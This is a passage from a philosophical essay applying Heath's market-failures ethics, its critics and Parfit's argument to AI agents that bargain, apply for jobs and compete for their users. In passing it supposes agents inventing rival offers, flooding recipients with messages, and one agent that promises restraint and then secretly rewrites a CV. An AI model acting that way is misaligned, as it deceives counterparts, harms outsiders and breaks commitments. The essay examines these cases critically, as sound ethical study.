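### What the rules would mean for an agent

Heath thinks managers owe loyalty to the firm's owners but can, within limits, treat customers and suppliers as opponents. Similarly, Ana's agent could be loyal to Ana and treat a seller as an opponent.

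| What Ana's agent does | Where her gain comes from | Heath's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Haggles hard over a bicycle | The seller accepts less | Permit it |
| Switches to a cheaper supplier | The new supplier's lower costs | Permit it |
| Invents a rival offer | The seller's false belief | Forbid it |
| Holds six restaurant tables and cancels five | Costs to the restaurant and other diners | Forbid it |
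| Sends thousands of untargeted messages | Recipients' time | Forbid it |

It is harder to judge whether a loyal agent should hide information. Ana's agent won't tell a seller the most she would pay, and secrets like this make some worthwhile deals fail. Heath permits hard bargaining, so he presumably permits the secret. But he forbids deception, which would rule out saying "this is my final offer" when that is untrue, as it often is.

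Insurance is an even harder case. If Cara's agent learns that she is ill and keeps buying cover at the same price as healthier customers, she profits from something the insurer doesn't know. A strict reading of the rule would require her agent to tell the insurer. Under an impartial standard, it might be better for the agent to keep quiet, because Cara needs the money more than the healthier customers who subsidize her.

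### Three objections

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, uses the theory of the second best against Heath. Steinberg concludes that Heath's approach gives no substantive guidance, because real markets don't meet all the conditions for efficiency. The weedkiller monopolist fits this objection well. Its high price exploits market power, but a lower price would have done more damage to the beekeepers. Heath uses the same theory against the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that perfectly competitive markets need no morality.

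Heath had already responded to this problem in the 2014 book that Steinberg criticises, saying that his rules are rough guides and that every voluntary exchange benefits both sides. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, point out that a monopolist's overpriced sale also benefits both sides, so mutual benefit can't explain what is wrong with exploiting a market failure. Steinberg's conclusion still seems too strong. Although effects elsewhere in the economy can easily reverse the verdict on a price, they are much less likely to reverse it for an agent that floods a recruiter's inbox, and anyone who thinks they do should explain how.

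Endörfer and Larue object that Heath's approach demands either too much or too little. Suppose a factory pollutes a river and its customers live downstream. Some pollution may be efficient, because it might let the factory charge them less. To follow Heath's rule exactly, the factory would need to know how much pollution the customers would accept for each reduction in price, which only a perfect market would reveal. Ana's agent would have a similar problem working out how many job applications are too many.

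If firms need only make deals that benefit both sides, the approach demands too little. In another of Endörfer and Larue's examples, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red ones collapses, and she starves. No market has failed, so no one has broken Heath's rules. Heath could answer that governments can redistribute money, but redistribution leaves some people worse off, and he had recommended efficiency partly because everyone can gain from it.

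Endörfer and Larue propose a less demanding rule. People should make mutually beneficial deals, without discriminating on grounds such as race or sex and without exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. An agent could follow this more easily, since it wouldn't need to calculate an efficient number of emails. But one unwanted email wastes only a few seconds of its recipient's time, so the rule would permit it unless the developer had to count all its agents' emails together. Taken literally, the rule also wouldn't help Ann, because no market failure caused her ruin.

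Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach*, argue that efficiency is too narrow a basis for business ethics. In their view, markets are good because they satisfy people's preferences. This is a claim about consequences, so we should weigh that benefit against other moral considerations. An impartial standard supports much of this objection. If Ana is rich and the bicycle's owner is selling it to pay his rent, hard bargaining is efficient but may lower total well-being. In practice, though, Ana's agent can usually recognise its own lie but can't easily find out how poor the seller is.

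### Parfit's revision

Heath's rules mainly protect people outside the competition, while Parfit's argument starts from the interests of the people whom loyal agents serve. In Parfit's example, two parents each put their own child first. He calls their morality directly collectively self-defeating because, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than they otherwise would. Parfit judges this morality by the parents' own aims, so someone who believes in special obligations can't dismiss his objection as an outsider's complaint.

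He proposes a revision for these cases. Ideally, everybody should do what would better achieve everyone's aims, so each parent should save the other's child. In practice, each person should do this if they reasonably believe enough others will. The hiring example has the same structure, since Ana and Ben each expect 300 pounds with agents and 500 without. If Ana's agent stood down when Ben's did, it would be holding back for Ana's own sake.

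This argument does not help the passengers on the plane that Russell's assistant delayed. The delay benefited the user at their expense, so his loyal assistant did not defeat its own aim. The argument would apply only if everyone had such an assistant and the assistants kept delaying other users' planes.

The revision can also recommend too much restraint. If the agents of rival hotels all stopped cutting prices, every hotel would earn more, but guests would pay more. This would usually count as price-fixing under the law. Agents should therefore cooperate in this way only after someone has considered the people who benefit from their competition, as Heath's approach requires.

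### Holding back alone

Suppose Ana gives up her agent while Ben keeps his. She now expects 100 pounds instead of 300, and he expects 700. Their combined total rises by 200 pounds, the cost of her agent, but Ben gains 400 while Ana loses 200.

Holding back sometimes brings no overall benefit. In the town where 2,000 agents each apply to all 20 employers, one employer on average reads Ana's application. If only her agent goes back to a single application, that average falls to 0.05. The other applicants gain a total of 0.95 readings, far too few for any of them to notice, and employers are as busy as before.

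Firms face the same problem. Endörfer and Larue quote Heath's admission that any firm that was alone in following his rules "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace." In *The Corporation's Place in Society* (2016), a largely admiring review of Heath's book, Rauterberg considers the rules utopian and argues that today's markets effectively punish ethical conduct that reduces profits.

Heath answers that competitive pressure may excuse a manager who breaks the rules but can't justify breaking them. That distinction matters when we decide how much to blame a manager who cheated to avoid bankruptcy. It is less useful to someone designing an agent, who needs to know what the agent should do. If holding back alone would lose Ana a job she badly needs without helping anyone much, an impartial standard gives her agent little reason to do so.

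### One rule for millions of agents

An AI developer can change the behaviour of millions of agents at once, which no individual applicant or lawyer can do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, treats an assistant as misaligned if it favours its user too much at society's expense. It also warns that widely used assistants could run into collective action problems even if each served its own user well. Paliskara and colleagues' simulations of shared resources, one of the more direct tests since then, support this warning.

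The hiring example shows how much a developer's market share matters. Suppose candidates compete in random pairs, and a share *s* of them use one company's agents. The company tells those agents to stand down and charges nothing for this, while everybody else's agents still compete. A user of the restrained agent then expects

500*s* + 100(1 − *s*) = 100 + 400*s*

This is more than the 300 pounds they would expect if everyone competed, as long as *s* is above one half. A company with most of the market can therefore serve its own users better by restraining all its agents, which is loyal as a policy in the sense used earlier.

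But users of rival agents expect 300 + 400*s*, which is always 200 pounds more than the restrained company's customers expect. Those customers have a reason to leave, and as they do, the remaining customers have less reason to stay. Rivals could advertise an agent that never backs down, and some users could modify an agent themselves.

A conditional rule would avoid this. An agent would stand down only if it could verify that the other candidate's agent would do the same.

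| Share with the restrained agent | Always stands down: its users | Always stands down: rivals' users | Stands down conditionally: its users | Stands down conditionally: rivals' users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Half | 300 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 80% | 420 | 620 | 460 | 300 |
| All | 500 | – | 500 | – |

Under the conditional rule, joining never leaves a user worse off, and the gain grows as more people join. The rule is close to Parfit's practical advice, except that each agent checks one opponent instead of guessing what most people will do. It depends on the check being reliable, because an agent that promised to stand down and then secretly rewrote its user's CV would get 700 pounds.

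The table also leaves out employers. If the agents' work helps employers choose the better candidate, holding back could be a loss overall. The conditional rule doesn't protect outsiders either. Two agents that agree to stop flooding each other's users could still flood everyone else.

Conduct that is permitted for one agent can become forbidden when many agents do it. Heath allows hard bargaining, but he warns that buyers who jointly hold out for lower prices falsely signal to suppliers that there is too much of a product. If a developer tells a million agents to refuse any price above a certain level, each seems to be haggling for its own user, but together they act like a buyers' cartel.

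### The power this gives developers

A company that can restrain most of the agents in a market can also decide whose losses count and how hard people may compete. It might restrain them for bad reasons. For example, a company that earns commission from a hotel chain could tell its agents that haggling with hotels is inconsiderate, and users might never learn the real reason.

Even a well-meaning company would have to make contested judgements. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, argues that uncertain facts and vague concepts leave managers much more discretion under Heath's approach than it first seems. Bennett thinks managers should seek democratic guidance on how to use it. The case for this is probably stronger for an AI developer, because its rule might cover half the job applications in a country.

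Publishing the rules would help, because users could compare agents and critics could object to particular limits. A company could more easily defend a rule against lying than a limit on how many jobs users could apply for.

### Mediators between agents

A third party could instead change what the agents gain by competing. Madmon and Tennenholtz model the earlier stage at which people choose their agents. In their contract example, each side chooses a strong or a cheap AI model, and the second side can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each side does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second side does best to add the tool. They then get 3.90 each, but with two strong models and no tool they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

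Banning the tool doesn't achieve that outcome, because both sides still choose cheap models. A mediator who wanted both sides to gain would also have to make them choose the strong models, or compensate the tool's owner for the ban.

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe payments, recommendations and information as alternatives to a ban. They illustrate payments and recommendations with two agents that can negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both use ordinary language, the first side gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they use different formats, each loses 2.

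- **Payments.** A mediator promises the first side 6 if it uses language and the other doesn't. Language is then its best choice whatever happens, so the second side uses language too, and the mediator never has to pay.
- **Recommendations.** A mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the advice, and each expects 4.
- **Information.** A platform that knows more than the agents' designers about what users want decides how much to tell each of them.

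In the hiring example, a job site could charge slightly more than 200 pounds for using an agent. Ana and Ben would then each do better without one, whatever the other did, so neither would use an agent or pay the charge.

The job site would first have to detect the agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that payments are hard to enforce without a central authority, and that banning legitimate tools can hold back innovation or encourage people to get around the ban. They also accept that not every interaction needs a mediator. A mediator that profits when applicants compete also has little reason to stop the competition.

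### Law and market rules

A law can bind every developer, so users can't escape restraint by switching products. Law is therefore the best remedy for harms that are profitable and fall on outsiders. The developer's discretion is also less of a problem if a legislature sets the limits. But laws are slow to change, and a capable agent will find the loopholes unless its developer also tells it to respect the law's purpose.

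Endörfer and Larue distinguish market failures that occur because people won't follow the rules, can't tell what the rules require, or don't know the rules. A developer can deal with ignorance of the rules by writing them into its agents, and the law can deal with unwillingness by punishing violations. It is harder for either to help when people lack the information to tell what the rules require. Neither a developer nor a legislature knows how many applications Ana should send, so a small charge or a deposit may work better than a fixed limit.

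The choice therefore depends partly on what an agent can know. An agent can usually tell when it is about to say something false, so a rule against lying can apply to it directly. When the harm comes from many agents doing the same thing, a platform or regulator has a better view of the total.

Erlei and Meub's simulated markets for expert services allow a rough comparison between instructions and law. Without legal liability, experts attracted customers only if they were instructed to maximise the joint payoff, whereas with liability they attracted customers whatever their instructions.
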